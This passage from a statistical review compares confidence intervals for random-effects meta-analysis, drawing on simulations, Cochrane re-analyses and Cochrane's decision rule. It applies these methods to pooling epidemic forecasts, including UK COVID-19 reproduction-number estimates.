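The first three rows agree closely with the theory. When disagreement between equally precise studies dominates, the Wald interval should, under the t distribution, cover the mean 81% of the time with three studies and 88% with five. The simulation gave 82% and 88%. The Knapp-Hartung interval's coverage stayed between 94.1% and 95.4% at every level of heterogeneity and for every number of studies up to 100. The lowest value, 94.1%, is slightly too far from 95% to be chance. Each simulated study estimated its own variance, so the weights varied slightly even though the true precisions were equal.

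Cunen and Hjort simulated studies with 30 to 50 participants each and also found almost perfect coverage for the Knapp-Hartung interval with REML. Langan and colleagues report coverage of 94% to 96%, even with two studies. They drew study sizes at random between 40 and 400, so moderate differences in precision seem to have little effect on coverage.

A better estimator of τ² does not correct the Wald interval's low coverage. Noma and Schwarzer calculated the interval with DerSimonian-Laird, REML and Paule-Mandel, and coverage was nearly the same for all three, far too low with few studies. In the simulations by Langan and colleagues, changing the estimator moved Wald coverage by at most five percentage points, while changing the number of studies moved it by up to thirty. Coverage was lowest, at 65%, with two or three studies and an I² of 90%. When the pool is small, the choice between the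 Wald and Knapp-Hartung intervals therefore matters much more than the choice between REML and an older estimator.

### Coverage when one study dominates

IntHout and colleagues set the true effect to zero and counted how often each method gave a statistically significant effect. Each such result is a 95% interval that misses the true mean, so the rate should be 5%. The table shows the highest rates they found for continuous outcomes with an I² between 25% and 90%.

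| Trials (k) | Wald, equal sizes | Knapp-Hartung, equal sizes | Wald, one trial ten times larger | Knapp-Hartung, one trial ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5.4% | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 5.6% | 22.1% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 12.7% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 5.6% | 10% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 7.2% |

When one trial dominates, the Knapp-Hartung interval can miss the true value about twice as often as it should, even with ten trials. It still has better coverage than the Wald interval, but with ten trials their worst-case coverage is similar. These results use the DerSimonian-Laird estimator, but Röver and colleagues found essentially the same coverage with REML and Paule-Mandel in the same design.

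One unusually small trial distorted the error rate less than one unusually large trial did, and in the small-trial case the error rate was close to the nominal level with more than five trials. A small trial gets little weight whether or not the estimate of τ² is correct, but a large trial can dominate the pooled mean when τ² is mistakenly estimated as zero.

The same mechanism explains why moderate heterogeneity is the worst case. When τ² is moderate, the models differ enough to matter but not enough for a few forecasts to show it reliably. If τ² is zero, the large trial's heavy weight is correct. If τ² is very large, the estimate is rarely near zero, so the weights are nearly equal, as they should be. Kronthaler and Held found this pattern using REML with one or two large studies. The Knapp-Hartung interval's coverage was too low with up to twenty studies at an I² of 30%, with up to ten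 at 60%, and only with three at 90%.

The Knapp-Hartung interval can have poor coverage even when heterogeneity is high. In the last row of Partlett and Riley's results, τ² is ten times the ordinary within-study variance, yet the interval covers the mean only 85% of the time with three studies of mixed sizes. In that setting, a study a tenth of the ordinary size has a within-study variance as large as τ², so precision still affects the weights. A high I² alone therefore does not make the interval safe, because τ² has to be large compared with the variance of the least precise model as well as the typical one.

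### What the modified interval costs

Röver and colleagues found that the modified Knapp-Hartung interval largely prevented the excess errors in their unbalanced designs, and they recommend it for pooling a few studies that differ in precision. With REML, its lower limit on q changed 62% of the intervals on average, ranging from 29% to 82% across settings. It changed intervals most often when heterogeneity was low and there were few studies.

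The modification often makes the interval much wider than necessary. In Partlett and Riley's simulations with three equally precise studies, the modified interval had coverage of nearly 100% unless τ² was much larger than σ². According to the formulas for q, the modified interval for three equally precise models is on average 29% wider than the unmodified one when τ² = 0, and 12% wider when τ² = σ². With five models and τ² = 0, it is on average 18% wider.

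The modification does not guarantee correct coverage either. For three studies of mixed sizes and high heterogeneity, it raised coverage only from 85% to 88%. It sets a lower limit on q, which prevents the interval from shrinking when the studies agree too well but does not correct poor weights. Partlett and Riley favour the unmodified interval in most settings because its coverage stays close to 95% unless study sizes are very unequal. Röver and colleagues worry more about the unbalanced cases. They disagree largely about which error is worse. The case for the modified interval is stronger when pooling three or four forecasts with very different standard errors.

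### Other corrections and newer intervals

Some alternatives perform worse than either version. The Kenward-Roger method uses the curvature of the REML likelihood to adjust the variance of the mean and the degrees of freedom of the t distribution. In Partlett and Riley's simulations, its coverage was too high, close to 100%, for three to seven studies with one large study among them, unless τ² was much larger than σ². Coverage was too low with Sidik and Jonkman's bias-corrected robust variance. When study sizes were mixed and τ² = 10σ², its interval covered the mean only 66% of the time with three studies and 71% with ten.

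Cunen and Hjort tested II-CC-FF (independent inspection, confidence conversion and focused fusion), their general method for combining information. For the random-effects model, it gives a likelihood interval. The method finds the best-fitting τ² for each possible mean, and the interval contains the means whose likelihood is not too far below the maximum. The basic version's coverage was far too low when heterogeneity was large. A small-sample correction brought coverage close to 95%, but no closer than that of the Knapp-Hartung interval. Because the studies in this test were almost equally precise, the result does not show how II-CC-FF would perform with one forecast that is much more precise than the others.

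Kronthaler and Held propose an interval built from p-values. For a candidate mean μ, each study gives a one-sided p-value based on (yᵢ − μ)/√(σᵢ² + τ²). If μ is the true mean and τ² is correct, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so their sum has a known distribution. Edgington's method compares the observed sum with that distribution and keeps the values of μ for which the sum is not extreme. The interval can be longer on one side than the other, so it can reflect skewed estimates.

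This interval had coverage as low as 85% for small k when the formula used a single estimate of τ². The authors then allowed for uncertainty in τ² by drawing 100,000 values from a distribution based on the Q-profile method, drawing a mean for each, and taking percentiles of those means. Coverage was then close to 95% in most settings with heterogeneity and more than three studies, including those with one or two large studies where Knapp-Hartung coverage was below 95%. The new interval was also usually narrower. It was too wide on average when there was no heterogeneity, and slightly too narrow with three to five studies and an I² of 90%.

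Noma and Schwarzer use a similar procedure but draw each mean from a normal distribution. A short derivation shows how it relates to Knapp-Hartung. For equally precise models, each draw of the total variance σ² + τ² is

max(σ², (k − 1)S²/χ²)

where χ² is a random value from the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The draw of the mean is normal around ȳ with that variance divided by k. Without the maximum, the draws would follow ȳ + tS/√k exactly, and their percentiles would be the Knapp-Hartung limits. The maximum keeps each drawn variance from falling below the stated one.

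In Pool A (forecasts 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, each with a standard error of 0.1), the maximum affects fewer than 2% of the draws, so the interval is almost the same as the Knapp-Hartung interval, about 0.71 to 1.29. In Pool B, where the forecasts agree closely (0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03), the maximum affects about 98% of the draws, and the half-width is about 0.10, between 0.04 for the Knapp-Hartung interval and 0.16 for the modified one.

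In the simulations, this interval's coverage stayed close to 95% and was slightly conservative in several settings with five studies. The Knapp-Hartung interval did about as well and was somewhat shorter, though it undercovered slightly in some settings with very few studies. This is surprisingly good for such unequal variances, but Noma and Schwarzer calculated the Knapp-Hartung interval with Sidik and Jonkman's estimator of τ² instead of REML. That estimator is always positive, and Langan and colleagues found that it tends to be much too high when heterogeneity is low or moderate. A high estimate makes the weights more equal, which keeps a precise study from dominating the pooled estimate. The good coverage may therefore not carry over to an interval based on REML.

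Bakbergenuly and colleagues provide the closest evidence on equal weights. One of their intervals weights trials only by the number of patients in each group, so trials of the same size get equal weights. It uses the variance Σwᵢ²(σᵢ² + τ̂²)/(Σwᵢ)² and a t quantile. When τ² = 0, coverage was above 99% with five trials and about 96.5% with thirty, and it fell towards 95% as τ² grew. Teams that pool forecasts with equal weights and this variance formula can expect a conservative interval, provided that the stated variances are right and the errors are independent.

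### Non-normal effects

Most of these designs draw the underlying values from a normal distribution. Kronthaler and Held also used a moderately skewed distribution, and coverage fell only slightly, mainly at an I² of 90%. The inverse-variance mean remained unbiased, but the estimate from Edgington's method became biased when heterogeneity was large. IntHout and colleagues cite simulations by Kontopantelis and Reeves in which the Knapp-Hartung interval kept 94% coverage when effects were non-normal and heterogeneity was slight. With larger heterogeneity, a permutation method did better, but it needs more than five studies.

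For forecasts, a split between two camps of models is a more worrying departure from normality than skewness. Suppose the camps are equally common, perhaps because half the models use hospital admissions and half use case counts, and the models within each camp give almost the same answer. If θ is halfway between the camps and all the pooled models come from one camp, the interval will be narrow and miss θ. This happens a quarter of the time with three models and an eighth of the time with four. For equally precise models, the Knapp-Hartung interval contains θ in the remaining cases, so its coverage is 75% with three models, 87.5% with four and about 94% with five. The modified interval helps only if the models' stated standard errors are comparable to the gap between the camps.

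### What these simulations leave out for forecasts

All eight designs draw the studies' errors independently, so as the number of studies k grows, Wald coverage approaches 95% and most of the remaining errors in the Knapp-Hartung interval disappear. If the models share an error, adding models makes coverage worse. The good results for pools of ten or more studies therefore transfer least well to forecasts.

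The simulated studies also do not misstate their variances systematically. In Partlett and Riley's design, a study's estimated variance typically differs from the true one by about a quarter, but it is right on average. A forecasting team, however, may state half or twice its true standard error every week. If four equally precise models all state half their true standard error and τ² = 0, the coverage of the Wald interval falls from 96% to 88%. The coverage of the Knapp-Hartung interval stays at 95%, because the stated variances cancel out of it. If only some teams understate their uncertainty, the stated variances do not cancel, and those teams get too much weight. None of the eight simulations tests this case, although it may be the usual one in forecasting.

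The pooled mean is biased downward when the standard error rises with the forecast. Bakbergenuly and colleagues found the pooled mean unbiased, which they attribute to each trial's estimate being independent of its variance. Forecasts of counts are rarely independent of their variances, because a team that expects more admissions usually states a wider range. Take forecasts of 70, 100 and 130 admissions, each with a standard error of 30% of the forecast. Inverse-variance weighting with REML gives a pooled mean of about 89, well below the plain average of 100, because the lowest forecast looks the most precise. Pooling the logarithms makes the three standard errors equal and gives about 97 after converting back. Neither REML nor the Knapp-Hartung adjustment can correct this bias, because both leave the interval centred on the same weighted mean.

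## Re-analyses of published data and the rules drawn from them

Re-analysing thousands of published meta-analyses shows how often two methods disagree and by how much. It can't show which method is right, because the true mean is unknown, whereas the designers of a simulation set the true mean and can count how often an interval misses it. Re-analysis also supplies facts that those designers have to assume, such as how often the estimate of τ² is zero in practice. Most of this work uses reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical research. Cochrane has since adopted a rule for choosing between the Wald and Knapp-Hartung intervals.

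### How often the method changes the result

Veroniki and colleagues bring together several of these comparisons. In 920 Cochrane meta-analyses of at least three studies, 45% of results were statistically significant with the Wald interval and 35% with the Knapp-Hartung interval. The figures were 43% and 34% in 434 meta-analyses with yes-or-no outcomes, and 51% and 40% in 255 with continuous outcomes. In each set, switching to Knapp-Hartung removed about a fifth of the significant results. Some of those were probably false positives, since Wald intervals exclude the true mean too often when k is small, but the data don't show which ones.

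The estimator of τ² matters much less. Kontopantelis, Springate and Reeves (2013) re-analysed 57,397 meta-analyses in *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data*. About 6,000 of them had originally used inverse-variance weights with the DerSimonian-Laird estimator. Replacing that estimator with REML changed whether the result was significant in only 3% of these.

An example from Cochrane's training material shows both effects. Veroniki and McKenzie (2024), in *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*, present six trials of acupuncture for period pain (RevMan is Cochrane's software for reviews). A second set of slides (Veroniki and McKenzie, 2025), *Demonstration of New Random-Effects Methods in RevMan (webinar 2)*, adds more results for the same trials. These are the 95% intervals for the average change in symptom score:

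| Estimator | τ̂² | Wald | Knapp-Hartung |
|---|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird | 1.43 | −3.33 to −1.17 | −4.12 to −0.37 |
| REML | 2.82 | −3.73 to −0.84 | −4.19 to −0.39 |

With REML, the Knapp-Hartung interval is 31% wider than the Wald interval. Nearly all of the extra width comes from using the t quantile for six studies instead of the normal quantile, so the Knapp-Hartung scaling factor q must be close to 1. Switching from DerSimonian-Laird to REML widens the Wald interval by a third but the Knapp-Hartung interval by only 1%. The slides use this case to illustrate that DerSimonian-Laird often underestimates τ². That claim has to rest on simulations, because the 95% interval for τ² in these trials (0.82 to 19.5) includes both estimates.

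### Intervals that become narrower

In *Hartung–Knapp method is not always conservative compared with fixed‐effect meta‐analysis*, Wiksten, Rücker and Schwarzer (2016) compared the Knapp-Hartung method with the standard DerSimonian-Laird analysis in 157 meta-analyses. Knapp-Hartung usually gave the wider interval, but in some meta-analyses with very similar study results it gave a narrower interval than the common-effect model. They recommend running a common-effect analysis as a check.

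The 2024 slides include a case where the Knapp-Hartung interval is narrower than the Wald interval, in a comparison of social norms programmes with controls for alcohol-related problems. The estimate of τ² is zero and the pooled effect is −0.46. The Wald interval runs from −0.95 to 0.04 and the Knapp-Hartung interval from −0.77 to −0.14, so only the Knapp-Hartung interval excludes zero. The widths imply a q of about 0.24. With six studies and no real heterogeneity, a q that low would arise by chance about one time in twenty. A Cochrane conference abstract about a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia is titled *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman confidence intervals can be bizarrely narrow when heterogeneity is very low*.

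Jackson and colleagues counted how common this is. They took the first meta-analysis with a yes-or-no outcome from each of 1,991 Cochrane reviews. They dropped six because REML did not converge with the software's default settings, and seven because two studies had reported exactly the same effect, which gives a Knapp-Hartung interval of zero width. With REML, the remaining 1,978 divide as follows:

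| | τ̂² > 0, Knapp-Hartung wider than Wald | τ̂² > 0, Knapp-Hartung narrower | τ̂² = 0, Knapp-Hartung wider | τ̂² = 0, Knapp-Hartung narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies | 220 | 0 | 310 | 72 |
| Three or more studies | 788 | 54 | 225 | 309 |

When the estimate of τ² was positive, the Knapp-Hartung interval was rarely the narrower one. When the estimate was zero, the Knapp-Hartung interval was narrower in about half of cases with DerSimonian-Laird and Paule-Mandel, as Jackson and colleagues report, but in 58% of cases with REML and at least three studies.

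They also prefer a Wald random-effects interval to a common-effect analysis as the check. The choice hardly matters, since the Knapp-Hartung interval was narrower than the Wald interval but wider than the common-effect one in only 39 of the 1,376 larger meta-analyses.

### Heterogeneity that goes undetected

Kontopantelis and colleagues argue that a zero estimate of τ², which often reassures reviewers, should worry them. They compared the share of zero estimates in the Cochrane data with the share in simulated meta-analyses where τ² was known. The real data had fewer zeros than simulations with low or moderate heterogeneity (an I² of roughly 15% or 35%). They infer that real heterogeneity is usually larger than reviewers assume, and that small meta-analyses often fail to detect it. The inference depends on the simulated studies being about as precise as the real ones, because more precise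 studies produce fewer zeros at the same τ².

They also tried a bootstrap version of DerSimonian-Laird, which draws k studies at random with replacement from the original k, estimates τ² from that sample, and averages the estimates from 10,000 such samples. This reduced the share of zero estimates from 51% to 31%. They acknowledge that part of the reduction is bias, because the method overestimates τ² in very small meta-analyses. The method also doesn't help when the results agree closely. In Pool B (forecasts of 0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03, each with a standard error of 0.1), every possible resample gives an estimate of zero.

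The bootstrap changed the statistical conclusion in 17% to 20% of the meta-analyses in which reviewers had found heterogeneity but used a common-effect model, and in only 1% to 3% of the other meta-analyses. Ignoring visible heterogeneity therefore affected conclusions far more than the choice of estimator did.

Their other suggestion, which is easier to apply to forecasts, is to assume a moderate and a large τ² and check whether the conclusion still holds. In Pool B, the Wald half-width is 0.10 if τ is 0, 0.14 if τ equals the stated standard error, and 0.22 if τ is twice the standard error.

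### Cochrane's rule

Until 2024, RevMan offered only DerSimonian-Laird and the Wald interval. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, describe the current arrangement. REML is the default estimator of τ². The Wald interval is still the default interval, but the software prompts users to change to Knapp-Hartung in some cases. Cochrane sets out the choice for review authors as a decision tree:

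| Estimate of τ² | Number of studies | Recommended interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Three or more | Knapp-Hartung | It allows for uncertainty in τ̂² |
| Above zero | Two | Wald | Knapp-Hartung is extremely wide |
| Zero | Any | Wald | Knapp-Hartung can be too narrow |

The advice for two studies has changed. In the October 2024 slides, RevMan was to calculate both the Wald and Knapp-Hartung intervals when τ̂² was positive. By January 2025, the slides recommended only the Wald interval. The handbook keeps part of the earlier approach by advising authors with two or three studies to compare the methods in a sensitivity analysis.

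The October slides also recommend always choosing the most conservative interval, because the Knapp-Hartung interval can be narrower than the interval from a common-effect analysis. The rule does not follow this recommendation.

### Testing the rule

If four models each have standard error σ and their forecasts have standard deviation S, the estimate of τ² is zero when S is at most σ. The Wald half-width is then 1.96σ/√4 = 0.98σ, and the Knapp-Hartung half-width is 3.18S/√4 = 1.59S. The Wald interval is therefore narrower when S is between 0.62σ and σ, and it is the recommended interval under the rule throughout that range.

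For example, halving the deviations from the mean in Pool A changes the forecasts from 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 to 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.1, with standard errors still at 0.1. S is then 0.091, so τ̂² is zero and the rule gives a half-width of 0.098, compared with 0.145 under Knapp-Hartung.

This is the usual outcome for four such models. When the estimate of τ² is zero, the rule gives the narrower interval 62% of the time if the true τ² is zero, and 70% of the time if it equals σ². In Jackson and colleagues' data, which include many larger meta-analyses, it would do so in 225 of the 534 cases with a zero estimate and at least three studies. The rule would give the narrower interval in 41% of all 1,978 meta-analyses, counting those with only two studies and the 54 in which the Knapp-Hartung interval was narrower despite a positive estimate.

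The rule also makes the interval jump when S passes σ. For four models, the half-width rises from 0.98σ to 1.59σ, an increase of 62%, although the forecasts have hardly changed. The choice of estimator can cause the same jump. In one of Cochrane's examples, DerSimonian-Laird gives τ̂² = 0 and REML gives 0.02. The pooled ratio is 0.32 either way, but the recommended interval is 0.21 to 0.47 with DerSimonian-Laird and 0.19 to 0.54 with REML.

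However, the rule's coverage is good on average. The table below shows results for a 95% interval, calculated with the formulas from the theory for four equally precise, independent models with correct standard errors. One alternative in the table, which Jackson and colleagues list among their options, is to report the wider of the Wald and Knapp-Hartung intervals.

| Choice of interval | All pools, τ² = 0 | All pools, τ² = σ² | Only pools with τ̂² = 0, τ² = σ² |
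|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's rule | 97% | 94.5% | 83% |
| Wider of Wald and Knapp-Hartung | 98% | 96.5% | 90% |
| Modified Knapp-Hartung | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Nearly all of the rule's misses occur when the estimated between-model variance is zero. If Kontopantelis and colleagues are right that real heterogeneity often goes undetected in small meta-analyses, the rule uses an interval that ignores this heterogeneity just when it matters most. Reporting the wider interval avoids the worst of this problem and has little downside.

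The handbook qualifies its rule in an example with three trials. All three favour the treatment, but τ̂² is large and the Knapp-Hartung interval includes both large benefit and large harm. The rule selects Knapp-Hartung, yet Deeks and colleagues suggest that the Wald interval might be preferable, because relying on the wider interval risks dismissing a potentially effective treatment. But when trials differ so much, agreement in direction among three of them is weak evidence about the mean. If the average effect were zero, three independent results would all fall on the same side of zero one time in four. Choosing an interval after seeing what it implies also comes close to trying several methods and reporting the most favourable result, a practice criticised in the January slides.

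### Two models

Suppose two equally precise models give forecasts that differ by d. Their standard deviation is d/√2, so the standard error of their mean is estimated as d/2. The t multiplier with one degree of freedom is 12.71, and the half-width of the Knapp-Hartung interval is

12.71 × d/2 ≈ 6.35d

If τ̂² is positive, the Wald half-width is 0.98d, about a sixth of the Knapp-Hartung half-width. Jackson and colleagues show that q is exactly 1 for any two studies with a positive REML estimate, even if they differ in precision. The Knapp-Hartung interval is therefore always 6.5 times as wide as the Wald interval for such pairs, including the two-study example in Cochrane's slides, where τ̂² is 0.259.

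Deeks and colleagues call the Knapp-Hartung interval excessively wide in this case and the Wald interval very likely too narrow. The Knapp-Hartung interval still has the right coverage when the forecasts are independent and equally precise, whereas the Wald interval's coverage can be as low as 70%.

Two forecasts give little information about θ. If they are independent and each is equally likely to be above or below θ, then θ lies between them half the time, so the range from the lower to the higher is a 50% interval. An 80% interval has a half-width of 1.54d, where d is the difference between the forecasts, and a 95% interval is about four times as wide. An analyst who needs an interval from two forecasts could report the 80% one, clearly labelled.

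### The remedies compared

A Bayesian analysis offers a compromise between the two widths by adding information about τ from outside the pool. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of τ are plausible before anyone sees the forecasts. The prior is weakly informative if it makes extreme values unlikely without favouring any narrow range. With a flat prior on θ, the calculation has three steps:

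1. For each value of τ, multiply its prior probability density by its restricted likelihood, exp(ℓ_R(τ²)), the function that REML maximises.
2. For each τ, take the normal distribution for θ centred at θ̂ with variance Var(θ̂), using that τ in the weights.
3. Average these normal distributions in proportion to the products from step 1, and report the central 95% of the result, called a credible interval.

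REML uses only the value of τ² at the peak of the likelihood. The Bayesian analysis uses the whole likelihood function, so it still allows for heterogeneity when the peak is at zero.

Friede and colleagues recommend a half-normal prior on τ with a scale of 0.5 or 1.0 for log odds ratios. This prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centred at zero. In their simulations, the resulting intervals usually had at least the stated coverage and tended to be shorter than modified Knapp-Hartung intervals, but the modified intervals are often wider than necessary.

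These scales do not apply to forecasts in other units. The table gives the half-widths of 95% intervals for two invented pairs of forecasts of a reproduction number, where each forecast has a standard error of 0.1. A half-normal prior puts 95% of its probability below about twice its scale.

| Method | Forecasts 0.8 and 1.0 | Forecasts 0.89 and 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Knapp-Hartung | 1.27 | 0.13 |
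| Modified Knapp-Hartung | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian, prior scale 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Bayesian, prior scale 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian, prior scale 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The Bayesian intervals have a usable width, but the prior largely determines that width. The forecasts in the first pair differ by ten times as much as those in the second, yet with the same prior the first interval is only about 10% to 15% wider. Changing the prior's scale from 0.1 to 0.5 makes an interval almost three times as wide. If the models differ more than the prior allows for, the interval will be too narrow, and an analyst will rarely be able to detect the mistake from two forecasts.

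In medicine, analysts can base the prior for heterogeneity on earlier reviews. *Implementing informative priors for heterogeneity in meta‐analysis using meta‐regression and pseudo data* draws on 3,873 meta-analyses containing 21,902 studies. Forecasters have no comparable archive, but a group that pools the same models every week accumulates a record of how much they disagree. This record is a better basis for a prior than a scale taken from log odds ratios.

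The modified Knapp-Hartung interval needs no prior and protects against chance agreement, but it is wide. For two equally precise models, its half-width is at least nine times the stated standard error, so the half-width is 0.90 even for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.91. The interval is a more realistic option with three or four models.

Reporting both the Wald and the Knapp-Hartung intervals shows that they differ but leaves the reader to choose between them. For forecasts of 0.8 and 1.0, the reader would see a Wald interval of 0.70 to 1.10 and a Knapp-Hartung interval of −0.37 to 2.17, and would probably use the narrower one. Veroniki and colleagues tentatively suggest using Knapp-Hartung as the standard method for five or more studies, and comparing at least two or three methods when there are fewer than ten. The comparison is most useful if the analyst names the main method beforehand.

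Huang and colleagues get more information out of each study by pooling results for subgroups of patients, such as men and women, instead of one result per trial. The degrees of freedom then depend on the number of subgroups, so the t multiplier is much smaller. Splitting forecasts by region or age group would not do the same for a pool of models. A model that is too optimistic in one region is likely to be too optimistic in the next, so two models with ten regions each should still be counted as two models.

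The analyst can also show the separate forecasts without pooling them, which avoids claiming more precision than the data can support. Under the same assumptions as for two forecasts, the range of the forecasts contains θ 75% of the time with three models and 87.5% with four. However, someone who needs a single number will still get one from the forecasts, perhaps by picking a favourite.

With two models, the best default is to show both forecasts and add a Bayesian interval only if the prior has a real basis. With three or four, the wider of the Wald and Knapp-Hartung intervals is a reasonable minimum. The modified interval is safer if the models differ greatly in precision or if a miss would have serious consequences.

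### Applying this to forecasts

The relative widths of the intervals follow from arithmetic, so they are the same for trials and forecasts. The frequencies found in trials do not carry over to forecasts, because forecasting teams choose what their stated uncertainties include. If the teams are cautious, the between-model variance could be estimated as zero most weeks.

Cochrane's fallback is also harder to justify for forecasts. Trials of the same drug in similar patients may have almost the same true effect, and the Wald interval is then appropriate. Models with different structures and assumptions are unlikely to have identical underlying values, so a zero estimate of τ² usually means the pool was too small to measure the difference. The fallback also relies entirely on the stated standard errors. Suppose τ² is zero and every team in a pool of four states half its true standard error. Among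 the pools where the estimate of τ² is also zero, the Wald interval covers θ only 67% of the time.

Trial reviewers usually apply the rule once, but a forecasting group may pool every week. Because τ̂² from a small pool often moves between zero and positive values, the rule would keep switching between the two intervals, and readers could mistake the changes in width for news about the epidemic. A group can avoid this by using one interval throughout or by always reporting the wider of the two, whose width changes smoothly as the forecasts move apart.

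## Field use: UK estimates of the COVID-19 reproduction number

Maishman and colleagues pooled estimates of the reproduction number R(t) and the daily growth rate r(t) from 12 COVID-19 models for 12 UK nations and regions, all with the same cut-off date. When an epidemic is growing, R(t) is above 1 and r(t) is above 0. Each region had between 8 and 11 estimates of R(t), 124 in total. They kept the models and regions anonymous but published the estimates, so anyone can redo the pooling.

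### From percentiles to a pooled interval

Random-effects pooling needs an estimate and a standard error from each model, but the modelling teams submitted percentiles. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take the model's median as its estimate.
2. Measure the distances from the median to the 5th and 95th percentiles, and divide the larger one by 1.645 to get the standard error.
3. Calculate Bowley's skewness, (Q₇₅ + Q₂₅ − 2Q₅₀)/(Q₇₅ − Q₂₅), where Q₂₅, Q₅₀ and Q₇₅ are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. It is zero when the quartiles are equally far from the median.
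4. If the skewness is above 0.5 or below −0.5, fit a gamma distribution to the percentiles and use its mean and standard deviation instead.
5. Estimate τ² by REML.
6. Calculate the plain mean of the estimates, with a 90% Wald interval and a 90% Knapp-Hartung interval.

Step 2 is deliberately cautious. In region 10, the paper's worked example, it gives an average stated variance about a fifth larger than the one calculated from half the width of each model's interval.

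Step 4 hardly mattered, because only one of the 124 estimates of R(t) crossed the threshold, and it did so by 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, almost certainly a floating-point rounding error. Using the gamma distribution's standard deviation, which the authors describe as a conservative choice, here lowered the standard error from 0.0034 to 0.0028 for a model that already had the smallest standard error in the pool.

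### Region 10 and the case for equal weights

Eleven models supplied an estimate for region 10. The table adds two calculated columns: the weight each model would get under inverse-variance weighting and its share of the summed stated variance, Σσᵢ².

| Model | Estimate of R(t) | Standard error | Inverse-variance weight | Share of Σσᵢ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.079 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.074 | 3% | 5% |
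| 3 | 0.740 | 0.079 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.237 | 0.3% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.795 | 0.003 | 36% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.026 | 15% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.786 | 0.123 | 1% | 13% |
| 9 | 0.938 | 0.135 | 1% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.008 | 32% | 0% |
| 11 | 0.929 | 0.064 | 4% | 3% |
| 12 | 0.760 | 0.061 | 4% | 3% |

With inverse-variance weights, models 5 and 10 would supply more than two-thirds of the pooled estimate. Yet their 90% intervals, 0.790 to 0.800 and 0.818 to 0.843, do not overlap, and their estimates differ by more than four times the standard error of the difference. At least one of the intervals therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in R(t). Equal weights are meant to guard against this kind of overconfidence. In the 2021 version of the paper, Maishman and colleagues recommend equal weights only for this setting, not for meta-analysis in general.

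Equal weights prevent the most confident models from determining the centre of the interval, but its width then depends mostly on the least confident ones. Model 4 alone accounts for nearly half of Σσᵢ², and models 4, 7 and 9 together for more than three-quarters. This is usually safer than letting confident models determine the centre, since a very cautious team can only widen the pooled interval.

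REML weights each squared residual by wᵢ², so models 5 and 10, which have the smallest standard errors, have about 90% of the weight in the estimate of τ². The estimate, 0.000427, corresponds to a between-model standard deviation of 0.021 and mostly reflects the difference between those two models' estimates. Its published standard error, 0.000555, is larger than the estimate.

These are the pooled 90% intervals for region 10, with the ordinary t interval added for comparison. The journal's table labels the pooled intervals as 95%, but the numbers match 90% intervals.

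| Method | Pooled estimate | Half-width | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights, Wald | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Equal weights, Wald | 0.80 | 0.052 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Equal weights, Knapp-Hartung as published | 0.80 | 0.059 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Equal weights, ordinary t interval | 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

The published Knapp-Hartung interval is wider than the t interval because it includes the stated uncertainties, which the t interval ignores.

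### Models that agree more closely than expected

The sample variance S² of the eleven estimates is 0.0058, and the average stated variance is 0.0106. If the stated variances were correct and the errors independent, S² would be 0.0106 on average, or higher if τ² were positive. The models therefore agree more closely than their stated uncertainties imply.

Most of the discrepancy comes from model 4, which has a standard error of 0.24 but an estimate only 0.05 from the mean. Without it, S² is 0.0062 and the average stated variance is 0.0060. Even with model 4 included, an S² this low would occur by chance about three times in ten if τ² were zero, because S² depends heavily on that model's very uncertain estimate.

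The other regions show the same pattern. S², calculated from the published intervals, is below the average stated variance in 11 of the 12 regions, but in only about half of them when model 4 is excluded. The regions are not independent tests, because the same models appear in each. But model 4's intervals are clearly far wider than its distance from the other models would suggest. They may be too wide, or they may account for sources of uncertainty that the other teams left out.

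Model 4 doesn't fully explain the agreement. Without it, the spread of the estimates is still about what the stated uncertainties alone would produce, so there is little left to attribute to τ². That is surprising for models with different structures and different data. Some of the other teams may also have overstated their uncertainty, or shared data may be making their estimates more alike. Models 5 and 10, however, disagree far more than their stated uncertainties imply. Comparing S² with the average stated variance shows only the net result of these opposing effects.

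The t interval is the better choice only if the wide intervals overstate the uncertainty. The safer option is to take the larger of S²/k and Σ(σᵢ² + τ̂²)/k² as the variance and use the t quantile. For region 10, this gives a half-width of 0.057, close to that of the published Knapp-Hartung interval.

### Wald against Knapp-Hartung in the twelve regions

For R(t), the Knapp-Hartung interval was wider in seven regions and the Wald interval in five. The endpoints of the two intervals differed by at most about 0.02. The authors conclude that either method is adequate with this many models, and that Knapp-Hartung is preferable when there are only a few.

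The count of seven depends on their formula for q, which tends to give too large a value when models differ in precision. The ordinary t interval would nearly reverse the result, since it is clearly narrower than the Wald interval in eight regions, about the same in three and clearly wider in only one. Two analysts who both report using Knapp-Hartung with equal weights could therefore disagree about whether it widened the interval.

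Only about half of the models gave a growth rate, and region 12 had only three that did. For the growth rate, the Wald interval was wider than the Knapp-Hartung interval in eight of the twelve regions. With six models, a 90% Knapp-Hartung interval is narrower than the Wald interval only if q is below 0.67, and with three models only if q is below 0.32. So in most regions the models' growth rate estimates were much closer together than their stated uncertainties implied.

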